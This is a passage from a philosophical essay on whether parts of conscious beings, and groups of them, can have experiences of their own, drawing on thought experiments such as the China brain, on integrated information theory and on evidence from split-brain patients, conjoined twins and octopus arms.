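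The reply shows that counting neurons isn't enough. It is less effective against subsystems that have their own inputs and outputs, such as the enteric nervous system, the network of nerves in the gut. Muehlhauser notes that this system would go on coordinating digestion even if someone cut its main connection to the brain, so it can operate in isolation. Brian Tomasik, in an essay on his website Reducing Suffering, finds it plausible that the system is conscious to some degree. But its ability to operate in isolation doesn't show that it is conscious in isolation, and it is unclear why coordinating digestion should require experience.

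The first premise is clearly true of many composite agents. A firm's employees, for example, would be conscious if they left the firm. It is harder to say whether the firm itself could also be conscious.

### A mind made of people

In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), Block attacks functionalism with the best-known example of a whole with conscious parts. He considers a version of the theory on which a table could describe a person's mind completely. Each line of the table gives a current state and input, and the next state and output.

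In one thought experiment, a body looks like yours but has a crowd of little men in its head instead of a brain. A card on the wall shows the system's current state, and lights show its sensory input. One man's whole job is to press output button 191 and change the card to M when the card shows G and light 17 comes on. Each of the others handles a different combination of state and input. None of them needs much intelligence or any idea of what the body is doing, but together they make it behave as you would.

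Block then replaces the little men with the people of China. The government gives about a billion citizens two-way radios that connect them to each other and to an artificial body, and satellites show everyone the system's current state. For an hour, this "China brain" has the same functional organisation as you. If functionalism is true, it also has the same mental states, including any pain you are in. Block thought it obvious that the system would feel nothing, and concluded that functionalism implies that too many things have minds.

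Some functionalists question whether the example is possible. *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument* (Sayan 1987) reports an argument by Paul and Patricia Churchland that a table capturing the complexity of a mind would need at least 10³⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ little men. If so, a billion people couldn't implement such a table, and our intuition about them is weak evidence of what functionalism implies.

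Others accept the result. Roelofs argues that the China brain would be conscious, but is less sure about systems in which every operation passes through a single slow bottleneck, such as one man following a rulebook. Such a system could give the same answers as a person while processing the information very differently.

Fischer and colleagues treat the second premise of the subsystems argument as a way of accepting the China brain. The citizens are conscious before they pick up their radios, and taking part in the China brain doesn't change that. If the China brain is also conscious, then conscious beings can be parts of another conscious being.

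That doesn't quite establish the premise, which says that a subsystem *never* loses consciousness by being part of a larger conscious system. Each citizen keeps a complete brain, and passing on radio messages barely changes how it works, but a brain region might work very differently by itself. The premise is most plausible if "in isolation" means that the region does exactly what it does inside the brain, with some device supplying the same inputs. But that reading makes the first premise harder to support. A hemisphere that has to run a body alone may do things it never did as half of a brain, so its consciousness then isn't strong evidence that it was a separate subject before.

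### Rules against nesting

One can also reject the second premise by denying that conscious beings can contain other conscious beings. Schwitzgebel calls this kind of rule an anti-nesting principle. A strict version rules out all such nesting, while a restricted version rules it out only under certain conditions.

In the 1960s, while defending functionalism, Hilary Putnam stipulated that an organism that can feel pain cannot be decomposed into parts that could each feel pain separately. He wanted to avoid counting a swarm of bees as a single subject of pain. Schwitzgebel (2014), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, objects that Putnam never explained why this would be absurd. An actual swarm of bees may feel nothing, but it doesn't follow that no possible swarm could feel pain.

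Block gave a counterexample to a strict anti-nesting principle, which says that nothing with conscious parts is conscious. Suppose tiny conscious organisms get into your brain and each decides to do the work of one neuron. You behave exactly as before and still say that you are conscious, but the principle implies that you are not. It is hard to believe that your consciousness could depend on a fact about your neurons that makes no difference to anything you do or think.

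Roelofs describes a more ordinary difficulty for a strict anti-nesting principle. We naturally say that you are conscious and that your brain is too. If you are a whole organism, your brain is part of you, so the principle implies that one of these statements is false. Roelofs says that both are true because you and your brain share a single stream of consciousness. A defender of anti-nesting could allow this exception and rule out only parts with a separate stream, which would still exclude conscious subsystems.

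Giulio Tononi's principle belongs to integrated information theory, which equates consciousness with a measure of integrated information, written Φ (the Greek letter phi). If every system with Φ above zero were conscious, a brain would contain a huge number of nested subjects, so Tononi added the *exclusion postulate*, under which only the system with the higher Φ is conscious when one integrated system is inside another. If a brain has a Φ of 50 and a region within it has a Φ of 20, the brain is conscious and the region is not. If the region's Φ rose to 60, the region would become conscious and the brain as a whole would stop being conscious.

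Tononi defends the postulate with Occam's razor, the rule against positing more entities than we need. He also thinks it absurd that a conversation between two people could produce a third consciousness. Schwitzgebel doubts that Tononi can rely on this intuition, since Tononi's theory already attributes a small amount of consciousness to a photodiode. Occam's razor is also hard to apply to parts and wholes. Someone who believes in a proton and an electron doesn't usually regard the hydrogen atom they make up as an unnecessary extra entity.

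The exclusion postulate also has a strange consequence. Suppose a country holds an enormous election with so many ballot measures that the country's Φ approaches that of a single voter's brain. At some point, one more postal vote would raise the country's Φ above the voters' own, and they would all lose consciousness at once, even though their brains and behaviour would not have changed.

Exclusion still allows some hidden experiences, because it applies only when one system contains another. Two separate networks in the same brain could each have a local maximum of Φ, and so both be conscious. Muehlhauser has the impression that the theory's supporters think many supposedly unconscious processes are conscious without our being aware of it. "The whole" would then be ambiguous again, because the network that produces speech would be one subject and the silent network another, while the organism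 containing both would not be conscious.

### Is the United States conscious?

Schwitzgebel's main argument goes in the opposite direction, from individuals to groups. He addresses materialists, who think that we are conscious because of how our matter is organised. Most of them believe that rabbits are conscious, and most would accept that aliens who behaved much as we do could be conscious even without neurons. Schwitzgebel argues that these views make it hard to deny that the United States is conscious, in addition to the people in it.

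He imagines two species to weaken our resistance. The "supersquids" have brains spread over a thousand limbs, which they can detach and send hunting while staying in contact by light signals. They write philosophy and talk about their dreams. The "antheads" look like woolly mammoths and behave like rather slow human beings, but ten million insects do the work of their neurons. An anthead may love Shakespeare, although no insect inside it knows who Shakespeare was. If both kinds of creature are conscious, then a conscious being's parts can be separated in space, and they can be animals.

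Schwitzgebel then compares a country with a brain. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with around 10³ connections each, which makes 10¹⁴ connections. The United States has about 3 × 10⁸ people, and a human eye has about 10⁸ light-sensitive cells. Much of what people see results from what other people have done. If one three-hundredth of this visual stimulation counts as an exchange of information between people, the total is

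(3 × 10⁸ × 10⁸) / 300 = 10¹⁴.

Schwitzgebel concedes that quantity of information isn't enough, since a very large download wouldn't be conscious. But the United States also pursues goals, responds to threats and represents itself. It counts its own population, watches for asteroids and announces its position on foreign affairs. It can easily report some of its internal states, such as who won the last election, but not others, such as how many foreign spies work in its intelligence service. Schwitzgebel thinks it does at least as well as a rabbit on these measures.

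The comparison is weakest on integration. People could be connected by 10^14 links without combining their information, and the hidden-profile experiments showed that even groups of four often fail to combine what their members know. Christian List doubted that groups have experiences partly for this reason. Andy Clark similarly suggested that consciousness needs the fast, synchronised signalling found in brains. Schwitzgebel replies that this would exclude a planet-sized alien whose thoughts took hours to cross its body, however intelligently it behaved. That is a good objection to requiring speed, but a country could still have too little integration however fast its signals were.

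David Chalmers suggested, without endorsing it, another way to deny that the country is conscious. Perhaps its abilities come mostly from the abilities of its people and only slightly from how they interact. If an anthead had just two people in its hump, who talked over what it should do next, all the intelligence would be in those two people, and there would seem to be no need to add a third mind. Schwitzgebel answers that, at least according to global workspace theory, a human mind's abilities also come mostly from its subsystems, and nobody takes this as a reason to doubt that people are conscious.

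He doesn't claim to have established that the United States is conscious. He allows that his argument may instead be a challenge to find a better theory, or a reason to distrust theories that try to cover every possible mind. In *Kammerer's New Anti-Nesting Principle* (2015), he gives two options for someone who thinks people are conscious but groups and parts of people are not. They can hold that only whole people have some structural feature that consciousness requires, or that consciousness doesn't nest for some other reason.

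### A more careful exception

François Kammerer tries to provide such a reason for groups. Kammerer (2015), in *How a materialist can deny that the United States is probably conscious*, agrees that Putnam's rule is too strong and offers a restricted one. Suppose that a whole is organised in a way that would normally give it a certain conscious state. According to Kammerer, it lacks that state if two conditions both hold:

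- **A.** Some part has a role that it can perform only by having conscious mental states about the whole, such as beliefs about what the whole is or should do.
- **B.** If no part performed a role of this kind, the whole would no longer have the organisation that would normally make it conscious.

Antheads can be conscious under this rule, because their insects have no thoughts about the anthead and unconscious neurons could do the same work. Block's organisms wouldn't stop you from being conscious, because an ordinary neuron could replace any of them. The United States fails the rule. Its citizens vote, pay taxes and go to war partly because they have thoughts about the country, and it would not behave as it does if nobody had such thoughts. A firm whose managers plan for it would seem to fail for the same reason.

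The rule applies to particular conscious states, so a whole can have some and lack others. Suppose brilliant microscopic organisms have replaced some of a woman's neurons, and they decide to make her explain a theorem that no human could understand. They have to guide her speech the whole time she talks. Kammerer says she has no conscious thoughts about the theorem, although she hears herself talking and still has her other experiences. If the organisms had instead changed her brain once so that she could explain the theorem without them, her thoughts about it would be conscious.

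To show that his rule isn't arbitrary, Kammerer derives it from a version of Occam's razor. We should not attribute consciousness to something if the mental states of other subjects already explain its behaviour. This is why we don't attribute feelings to a puppet when we can see the puppeteer.

Schwitzgebel replies in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?* (2016) that the rule still allows some groups to be conscious, which was the point he cared about most. The rule may not even exclude the United States, because he uses the name for a scattered physical thing made up of people and perhaps their computers, while citizens who think about "the United States" may have in mind a government or a stretch of land.

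His second objection concerns Leo, who manages video from part of an ocean trench for a conscious group. On Monday, Leo doesn't know that the group is conscious. On Tuesday he finds out, but his work doesn't change. On Wednesday he is depressed and nearly stops, but carries on because he doesn't want the group to lose its view of the trench. His thought about the group is now arguably necessary for his work, so the group stops seeing the trench. On Thursday he feels better, and the group can see it again. The video and the group's behaviour stay the same all week. Kammerer could avoid this result by saying that Leo's thought was never strictly necessary, since someone else could have done the job without it. But if that is enough to stop a case from meeting condition A, hardly any case will meet it, because functionalists think unconscious steps could carry out almost any task.

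Schwitzgebel also thinks that Kammerer's version of Occam's razor proves too much. The behaviour of a person's cells could in principle explain what she does, but this doesn't show that she has no mind. Group-level explanations are also sometimes simpler. Saying that an army landed on a particular beach because it offered the clearest route to the capital is much shorter than explaining the landing by every soldier's motives.

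Kammerer's principle does not rule out conscious subsystems, even if it works for groups. It rules out consciousness only in wholes, and only when a part has thoughts about the whole. Nobody supposes that an edge detector has thoughts about the person whose brain it is in. So if the detector would be conscious by itself, the principle allows both it and the person to be conscious.

### What a lack of awareness can show

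Tomasik considers a quicker argument against conscious subsystems, which many people will find persuasive. It holds that if part of my brain were having experiences, surely I would know, and since I am unaware of any, my brain's subsystems are not conscious.

The China brain shows how a whole can be wrong about its parts' experiences. Suppose that its citizens are exhausted and miserable while they simulate a person who is relaxed and happy. The China brain has access to its own inputs and thoughts, but it can't introspect its citizens' minds. If someone asks whether any part of it is suffering, it will say no, just as you would. That answer would be false whether or not the China brain itself feels anything.

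How much a lack of awareness shows depends on how the part connects to whatever produces the report. Let *H* be the hypothesis that a part is having an experience, and *E* the evidence that the whole reports nothing. By Bayes's rule,

*P*(*H*|*E*) / *P*(¬*H*|*E*) = [*P*(*E*|*H*) / *P*(*E*|¬*H*)] × [*P*(*H*) / *P*(¬*H*)].

Suppose a firm thinks it equally likely that the packer has a headache or doesn't. If she would report a headache nine times out of ten, and never reports one she doesn't have, the probability of hearing nothing is 0.1 if she has a headache and 1 if she doesn't. Hearing nothing therefore reduces the odds of a headache from 1:1 to 1:10, and the probability from 50 to about 9 per cent. But if the firm can't receive such reports, it would hear nothing whether or not she had a headache, so the probability stays at 50 per cent.

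Muehlhauser uses the term "hidden qualia" for experiences that introspection and speech can't reach, and suggests the brain's dorsal visual stream as a possible example. According to the neuroscientists Melvyn Goodale and David Milner, the brain uses this stream to guide movement and a separate ventral stream to recognise things. Most people who accept this account think the dorsal stream is unconscious, but Muehlhauser points out that it might be conscious and have no connection to the processes that introspect and report.

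An experiment he describes, by Hu and Goodale in 2000, shows what the dorsal stream seems to do. People briefly saw a virtual block next to another that was 10 per cent wider or narrower. When they used finger and thumb to show how big the first block was, they indicated a smaller size if its neighbour was larger. When they reached out to pick it up, they opened their hand by the same amount whichever neighbour they had seen. So some process guiding the hand was unaffected by the illusion that distorted their judgment. If they had to wait five seconds before reaching, the illusion affected their grip too, presumably because the grip now depended on a memory from the ventral stream.

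The experiment is evidence that information can guide a movement without determining what someone reports. It doesn't show whether the process that guides the hand feels anything, since people would give the same reports either way. Muehlhauser thinks the two-stream account itself has a good chance of being true, but also a good chance of being quite mistaken.

Some philosophers count access as part of what "conscious" means, so a state that nobody can think about or report is unconscious by definition. Tomasik doubts that such a definition is easy to state. A short program can print the sentence "I'm conscious that my input was 42", and in a very simple sense the number is available to it for reasoning, action and speech. Someone who doesn't want to call the program conscious has to require more sophisticated access and justify where they draw the line.

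Tying consciousness to access also doesn't settle whether a whole can be unaware of its parts' experiences, because a part may have access that the whole lacks. The packer can think about her headache and take a tablet for it, so the headache is conscious on any reasonable version of the access view, even if the firm never learns of it. The view counts against hidden experiences only in parts too simple to have the required access themselves, so it would rule them out far more easily in an edge detector than in a hemisphere.

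A better reason for doubt is that hidden experiences wouldn't help explain the evidence we have. Muehlhauser wants a theory of consciousness to show how being conscious leads people to say that they are. He agrees with the neuroscientist Michael Graziano that something's presence in the brain isn't enough to explain why people report it. People can't introspect their synapses or the blood flow in their heads, because no signal about them reaches the systems that control speech. By definition, hidden experiences don't produce the person's reports either, so a theory could explain everything people say about consciousness without mentioning them.

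Fischer and colleagues imagine a technology that would let subsystems report their own states. These reports could provide the missing evidence, but they would be hard to interpret. The device would give a subsystem a new capacity, so it might help create the reported experience rather than reveal one that already existed.

### What a strict principle leaves open

Someone who accepts a strict anti-nesting principle might conclude that a composite agent can't be unaware of its components' experiences. The principle doesn't imply this. It excludes only one of four possibilities:

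| Is the whole conscious? | Are any of its parts conscious? | Does a strict principle allow this? |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no |
| yes | no | yes, and the parts have no experiences for it to miss |
| no | yes | yes, and the whole can't share its parts' experiences |
| no | no | yes |

The third row describes what most people believe about firms. The packer feels her headache, but the firm isn't conscious. It still represents its market, pursues its aims and acts on them, so it is an agent by Kulveit's standard and by List and Pettit's. A strict principle therefore guarantees that the firm doesn't share the headache, but leaves open whether the firm has access to information about it.

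The strict principle is incompatible with unrestricted inheritance. If the firm inherits the packer's headache, the firm is conscious. The strict principle then implies that none of the firm's parts is conscious, but the packer is.

The principle gives a different result for a brain. We know that the person is conscious, so if her brain's subsystems are parts of the same conscious whole, none of them can be conscious, and they have no experiences for her to miss. With a robot, either the whole or some of its parts could be conscious. If its leg controller feels something when it slips, the strict principle implies that the robot as a whole feels nothing. The robot could still receive an alarm, choose another route and tell a caretaker that the floor is wet.

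## Evidence from divided brains, shared brains and octopuses

An anti-nesting principle has implications for a brain with conscious parts, but it can't be used to find out whether a brain has any. The nearest thing to an experiment is surgery to cut the corpus callosum, the thick band of nerve fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. Surgeons rarely do this now, but it can help control severe epilepsy when drugs have failed. If each hemisphere has its own experiences afterwards, the patient contains two subjects, and usually only one of them can talk.

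### The classic tests

In the 1960s, Roger Sperry, Michael Gazzaniga and their colleagues found ways to show a picture to only one hemisphere. Each hemisphere receives visual information from the opposite side of the point where someone is looking, and controls the opposite hand. In most people, the left hemisphere produces speech. Patients could name a picture that appeared on the right. When it appeared on the left, they said they had seen nothing, but their left hand could pick out the matching object.

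*Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020), a review by twelve researchers who disagree about what split-brain results mean, describes a patient called Joe. When the word "Texas" appeared on the left, his left hand drew a cowboy hat, and he couldn't say why. In another test, experimenters flashed a digit on the left and Joe guessed aloud what it was. His left hand pointed up or down to signal a higher or lower number until he said the right one. This looks like two agents talking to each other, but the review points out that one agent who knew the answer and had trouble saying it might behave the same way.

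Sperry's Nobel lecture, *Some effects of disconnecting the cerebral hemispheres* (1981), describes tests of the silent hemisphere. Patients used it to recognise photographs of themselves, their families and public figures, answering by pointing or with a thumb up or down. They also showed appropriate emotions and a sense of humour. Although they couldn't name what was in a picture, its emotional tone helped them guess aloud. So the speaking hemisphere could use the effects of a feeling that arose in the silent one, but not the details of what had caused it. Sperry thought that emotion crossed through the brainstem, which the operation leaves intact. His result doesn't settle whether the hemispheres shared one feeling, each had their own, or the speaking hemisphere was only registering changes in the body.

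The words "I saw nothing" come from the patient's left hemisphere, which is a component of the patient, much as a planner is a component of a robot. The classic tests show that one component lacked access to information in another, which does not establish that the patient was unaware of the picture. The whole patient contained the information and acted on it.

### Answering with either hand

Outside the laboratory, these patients seem ordinary. According to Sperry, someone who had recovered for six months to a year and had no other serious brain damage could usually get through a routine medical examination without the doctor noticing anything unusual. Patients also report feeling unchanged.

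In *Split brain* (2017), Yair Pinto and others challenged the classic result. They studied two patients whose scans confirmed a complete cut, and had them answer with the left hand, with the right hand or aloud. On the classic account, the left hand should do better with things on the left, and the right hand and speech with things on the right. But how the patients answered made no difference. They noticed things on both sides, and did well above chance at reporting what each thing was, where it was and how it was tilted. The results were the same when Pinto's group counted only confident answers. However, the patients couldn't compare something on the left with something on the right. Pinto's group concluded that the operation divides perception without creating two perceivers.

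De Haan and colleagues agree that every patient tested so far can detect and locate things anywhere in view, whichever way they respond. Patients can also tell whether two tilted lines, one on each side, would meet if extended. Those who told the early experimenters that they saw "nothing" may have meant that they couldn't identify what they saw.

Researchers disagree about how the information gets across. It could travel through connections deeper in the brain. A hemisphere may also have some control of the arm on its own side, so the hemisphere that saw the picture could be controlling the "wrong" hand. Or the hemispheres could signal each other through the body, which Volz, Hillyard and colleagues (2018) call cross-cueing in *Unifying control over the body*. They argue that a patient has years after surgery to learn cues as slight as an eye or facial movement, which an observer might never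 see.

One patient, LB, could say which number from 2 to 9 had appeared on his left, but larger numbers took him longer. He admitted that he counted silently until one number stood out. Pinto's group has objected that a cue can carry only about one bit, which is too little for most of their tasks. LB's counting suggests that a slow channel can carry more. If the eight numbers were equally likely, each correct answer conveyed 3 bits but took extra time. Reaction times are therefore important evidence, and Volz and colleagues complain that the 2017 study didn't report them for its spoken answers.

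Simple signals may have a faster route. *Interhemispheric Integration after Callosotomy*, a meta-analysis of fifty years of data, reports that after a complete cut, patients respond to a flash about 36 to 61 milliseconds more slowly when the flash and the responding hand are on opposite sides than when they are on the same side. This delay is longer than in healthy people, but too short for anything like counting to take place.

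The two camps also describe the 2017 results differently. Volz and colleagues say the patient could use the "wrong" hand or speech to report where something was, but not what it was. Pinto's group reports above-chance performance on both tasks.

Access depends less on the route information takes than on whether it arrives. If the speaking hemisphere got the number from a twitch in LB's face, he still had access to it, just as a firm can have access to an employee's headache through a form. The route may matter a great deal to how many subjects there are, however, since two people can exchange signals and remain two people.

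### Not noticing a gap

Pinto, Villa and colleagues (2023), in *Visual integration across fixation*, looked more closely at what one of these patients, DDC, couldn't do. Two shapes appeared for 0.12 seconds, and he said whether they were the same and how sure he was. He did better than chance when both shapes were on one side, but no better than chance when there was one on each side. Yet he was highly confident on only 21 per cent of the one-sided trials, compared with 52 per cent of the two-sided trials, which he said were easier.

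In a second experiment, DDC saw the two items one after the other. The first was a square or circle. The second was either a question mark, which meant he should report the shape, or an X, which meant he should choose the X instead. He could combine the two even when they were on opposite sides. Pinto and colleagues suggest that the operation removed a fast, automatic way of joining the two halves of the scene and left a slower, deliberate one. They can't rule out that DDC had also lost some insight into his own abilities.

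Either way, he could not tell that a comparison had failed. A lead agent is in a similar position when a subagent's summary leaves something out. His confidence is also a reason to be cautious about patients' reports that they feel unchanged, because someone can feel that his view of the world is whole when his brain isn't combining its parts.

### A centimetre of fibres

In *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025) studied four new patients. Surgeons had cut the whole corpus callosum in three of them but left about a centimetre at the back in the fourth, BT. This remnant, part of the splenium, normally carries visual information. The researchers therefore expected BT to have trouble with touch and language, but he had none.

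In one test, an experimenter touched a blindfolded patient's finger, and the patient had to indicate the same place on either the same hand or the other one. In another, the patient had to name an object held in the left hand.

| Patient | Corpus callosum | Months since surgery | Touch, same hand | Touch, other hand | Objects named, left hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BT | about 1 cm left | 70 to 87 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 4 of 5 |
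| TJ | fully cut | 34 | 26 of 26 | 4 of 30 | 0 of 1 |
| LJ | fully cut | 26 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 5 |
| NR | fully cut | 6 | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 3 of 5 |

TJ insisted that she felt nothing in her left hand, so the experimenters stopped the naming test after one object. But she could locate every touch on that hand as long as she answered with the same hand. She also failed to arrange coloured blocks into a pattern with her right hand and blamed her eyesight, then made most of the patterns easily with her left.

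Bekir and colleagues see no sign in these patients of the unified control that Pinto's group reported, but the numbers are small. NR named three of five objects with his left hand and BT named four, yet the study's statistical test classifies NR as disconnected and BT as normal. The patients with a full cut had also had at most 34 months to adapt before testing, while Pinto's had had many years, so both groups could be right about the patients they saw.

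BT's recovery may have taken time too. Two other patients with only the splenium left still had trouble with some tasks when researchers tested them within about a year of surgery. Tyler Santander and others found in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* that activity in BT's two hemispheres was still coordinated, much as in people with an intact corpus callosum. So a system's components may need only a narrow channel to share information, if they have enough time to learn to use it.

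*New findings in split-brain science* (Fernandez, 2025), a news article from the researchers' university, states in its headline that minimal connections can "unify consciousness". But BT's test results concern access, and the scans measured how activity in different regions rises and falls together, so neither shows how many subjects of experience there are.

### One subject, two, or something in between

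Philosophers disagree about whether phenomenal unity requires access unity, that is, whether there can be something it is like to have two experiences together when nobody can report or use them together.

Elizabeth Schechter has given the fullest argument that a split-brain patient contains two subjects. Joe Gottlieb, in a report for Rethink Priorities, summarises it roughly as follows:

1. Each hemisphere, with the structures it depends on, can support experience.
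2. The two sets of experiences are not access unified.
3. Experiences that are not access unified are not phenomenally unified.
4. So there are two experiential perspectives.
5. There is one subject for each perspective, so there are two subjects.

Volz and colleagues support the first two steps. They accept that the hemispheres interact, but think that the right one has its own stream of consciousness. Split-brain patients can match pictures to words and remember them, and can also do some tasks in parallel that healthy volunteers couldn't. In one experiment, patients remembered a different sequence of patterns on each side at the same time. In another, they searched a display about twice as fast when it was spread across both sides. Volz and colleagues find it hard to believe that the right hemisphere could do such sophisticated things without consciousness. Gottlieb finds this less convincing,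 because people do many sophisticated things unconsciously.

The third step is the most disputed, and the philosopher Tim Bayne rejects it. In *Phenomenal Unity*, a chapter of his book *The Unity of Consciousness*, he argues that experiences are states of organisms, not of hemispheres or other parts of brains, and that two experiences are unified when they are parts of a single larger experience. Bayne has suggested elsewhere that a split-brain patient has one stream of consciousness that switches quickly between the hemispheres. The patient would then experience the hat at one moment and puzzlement about it at another. If the switching view is right, people can do two tasks at once without being conscious of both at once.

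Recurrent processing theory offers another way for a split-brain patient to be one subject. When healthy people follow several moving objects, each hemisphere independently tracks those on the opposite side, but people seem to experience the whole scene together. De Haan and colleagues note that a split-brain patient might also have a single consciousness, with contents that have become harder to report. *The Disunity of Consciousness in Everyday Experience* (Schwitzgebel, 2024) gives a reason to distrust the comparison with healthy people. A child may think the refrigerator light is always on because it is on whenever she looks. Similarly, checking whether our experiences are unified might be what unifies them. Someone who drives while thinking about philosophy may have separate experiences of the road and the argument until she asks herself whether they are unified.

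Other philosophers doubt that the patient must contain exactly one subject or exactly two. Thomas Nagel argued in 1971 that no whole number of minds fits the evidence. He thought that our idea of a single mind comes from brains with working connections and may not apply here. A related proposal is that consciousness can be *partially unified*. Suppose that a patient's right hemisphere supports an experience of a frightening picture and the left supports an experience of the word "dog". A single feeling of unease might be unified with each experience, although the two experiences are not unified with each other. If so, we would expect emotion to cross between the hemispheres while details don't, as Sperry found, but two separate feelings of unease with a common cause would produce the same behaviour.

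In *Composite Subjectivity and Functional Structure*, Roelofs imagines a body controlled jointly by two brains, one in its head and one in its foot. On Roelofs's functionalist theory, there would be three subjects, the two brains and the whole, and the whole would have both brains' experiences, though these would not be unified. If a split-brain patient is similar, the patient shares everything that either hemisphere feels, but no part of the patient can report it all.

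Theories of consciousness don't agree either. *An information integration theory of consciousness*, an early statement of Giulio Tononi's view, models the operation as splitting one highly integrated system into two. Global workspace theory also seems to predict two subjects, since each hemisphere has its own frontal regions to broadcast information. But someone who already doubts these theories can count these predictions as further reason to doubt them. Gottlieb puts the probability of multiple subjects in a split-brain patient at no more than 10 per cent, partly because he assumes one subject per organism until there is strong evidence against it.

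### One hemisphere at a time

Researchers can also study what one hemisphere does when the other is absent or asleep. Before an operation, doctors sometimes use the Wada test, in which they put most of one hemisphere to sleep for a few minutes by injecting a drug into the artery that supplies it. Bekir's patients had the test to find out which side controlled speech. With the speaking side asleep, a patient usually can't talk but may still respond to simple requests.

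In some children with severe epilepsy, surgeons remove or disconnect a whole hemisphere of the brain. Many of these children can still hold a conversation, go to school and describe how they feel as they grow up, whichever side they lost. In a 2019 study, Dorit Kliemann and others scanned six adults who had had this surgery as children and found that the main networks in the remaining hemisphere were organised much as usual.

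These cases are good evidence that one hemisphere, with the brainstem and other deep structures, is enough for a conscious person. They don't show that a healthy brain contains two such persons, because a hemisphere may work differently once it has to control the body without the other.

A hemisphere disconnected by hemispherotomy is even harder to assess. Surgeons cut its connections but leave it in place with its blood supply. It receives almost nothing from the senses and can't move the body, so if it had experiences, nobody could find out by asking. De Haan and colleagues suggest looking for brain signals that accompany consciousness in other people. One candidate is the brain's response to a break in a pattern that lasts over many sounds, which occurs only when the person is fully conscious. The brain responds to a single odd tone even when consciousness is reduced.

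Using a similar approach in 2025, Michele Colombo and others recorded slow waves like those of deep sleep over the disconnected hemisphere in awake patients. This suggests that the isolated hemisphere is unconscious or nearly so. This evidence is indirect, though, because researchers learned what slow waves mean from whole people, who can later say whether they were dreaming.

### Sisters with a bridge between their brains

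Krista and Tatiana Hogan, twins born in British Columbia in 2006, are the reverse case. They are joined at the head, and a bridge of tissue connects their thalami, structures deep in the brain that relay signals from the senses. Each has her own brain and personality, and everyone around them treats them as two people.

Scans show the bridge, but most accounts of its effects come from the family and journalists. In a 2011 *New York Times Magazine* article, Susan Dominus described Tatiana, who dislikes ketchup, trying to scrape the taste off her own tongue while Krista ate some. Relatives also say that each girl can see what is in front of the other. According to Dominus, doctors once covered one girl's eyes and flashed a light at her sister's, and the first girl's brain responded. This is evidence that a signal crossed the bridge, but it doesn't show what, if anything, she saw. There seems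 to be no published experiment that carefully controls for what each twin could hear, feel or guess.

If the family is right, Tatiana has access to some information from Krista's tongue. It would still be unclear whether the twins share one taste or have two similar tastes with the same cause. If they disagree about a food, either they taste it differently or they react differently to the same taste. In either case, two subjects can apparently exchange sensory information inside one connected nervous system without becoming one subject.

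### When people deny knowing

Much of the split-brain evidence rests on patients saying they didn't see or feel something. Studies of dissociative identity disorder show why such denials need checking. People with this diagnosis seem to switch between identities, and one identity often claims to remember nothing another has done.

Rafaële Huntjens and others tested such claims in 2003 with 31 patients and 50 other volunteers, half of whom pretended to have the disorder. Patients learned a list of words as one identity and then switched to another. Twenty-one said the second identity remembered nothing of the learning session. But on tests of recall and recognition, the patients scored no differently from the volunteers who weren't pretending.

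The words were neutral, so painful or personal memories might still be hidden. In 2012 Huntjens and two colleagues tested eleven patients on details from their own lives that one identity claimed not to know. The patients' reactions suggested that they recognised the details anyway.

Both studies show that "I don't remember that" is weak evidence that the information is unavailable. They don't show that the patients were lying, because someone can sincerely feel that a memory isn't hers, and a slower or faster reaction is only evidence of influence, which can occur without access. TJ's claim to feel nothing in her left hand is better supported, because she also failed at tasks where she had every reason to succeed, such as pointing to the matching place on her other hand.

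Hypnosis shows the opposite danger, that a part may appear because someone asks for it. In the 1970s, the psychologist Ernest Hilgard told hypnotised volunteers that they would feel no pain and had them put an arm in iced water. Many reported little pain. He then suggested that a hidden part of them might know what was happening, and invited it to answer. Some volunteers reported much more pain this time, and Hilgard called the source of these reports the "hidden observer".

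Nicholas Spanos and Erin Hewitt (1980) varied what they told volunteers about the volunteers' hidden part. Those who heard that it would be more aware reported that it felt more pain, as Hilgard's volunteers had, while those who heard that it would be less aware reported that it felt less. If a hidden subject had been feeling the cold, its reports shouldn't have depended on what the experimenters led people to expect. The volunteers may well have felt more pain than they first admitted, but the experiment gives little reason to attribute that pain to a second subject.

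### Octopus arms

An octopus looks like a natural example of an animal with component agents. About a third of its neurons are in its central nervous system, and most of the rest are in its eight arms. An arm can do a good deal by itself. German Sumbre and others showed in 2001 that electrical stimulation could make an arm disconnected from the brain reach out almost normally. Gottlieb describes experiments from 1963 in which an amputated arm flinched from a pinprick and moved away.

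These findings encouraged the idea that the brain sends general commands and receives little information about how the arms carry them out. Tamar Gutnick and others tested this in 2020 with mazes that an octopus could explore with only one arm. The octopus had to choose between two paths it could not see, using the arm's movement in one version and what the arm touched in another. Octopuses learned both tasks, and Gutnick's group concluded that the central brain can use information from a single arm to direct that arm's movements.

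So an octopus has access to at least some of what its arms sense when a task requires it, though it may lack access to most of the detail, such as what each sucker is doing. The same arm can act on its own in one situation and send information to the central brain in another, so local control of an arm is not evidence that the octopus as a whole is unaware of what the arm senses.

Could an octopus's arms have experiences too? The philosopher Sidney Carls-Diamante argues that each arm is a cognitive system of its own because it stores and carries out patterns of movement. Gottlieb replies that this is a very loose notion of cognition, and that people who have lost feeling in their legs through spinal injury still pull a leg away from something that would normally hurt. He finds no evidence that an arm has a global workspace or can learn in the ways researchers treat as signs of consciousness.

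The best evidence of pain in octopuses suggests that it arises in the central brain. Robyn Crook injected acid into pygmy octopuses and found that they groomed the spot until she numbed it. They also came to prefer the chamber where they had received the anaesthetic to the one where they had received the acid. According to Gottlieb, Crook holds that the central brain processes information about the injection, so an octopus may feel pain *in* an arm without the arm feeling anything. Gottlieb gives a probability of 2.5 per cent to the hypothesis that an octopus normally contains up to nine subjects who can fare well or badly, one for the brain and one for each arm, and 3.5 per cent to the hypothesis that it does so only in unusual conditions, such as after amputation.

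His numbers depend on the starting assumption that each animal is one subject. Someone without that assumption would be less confident, because if nobody knows how to test an arm for consciousness, we should expect to lack evidence that arms are conscious whether or not they are. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith takes the possibility of conscious arms more seriously and suggests that brain and arms might sometimes be partly separate subjects that share a single pain.

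### What a part would have to do

These studies all measure what a subject says or does, or a brain signal that accompanies it. This is the right kind of evidence for access, but inferring experience from it requires an assumption about which abilities or signals go with experience. These disputes are mostly about that assumption.

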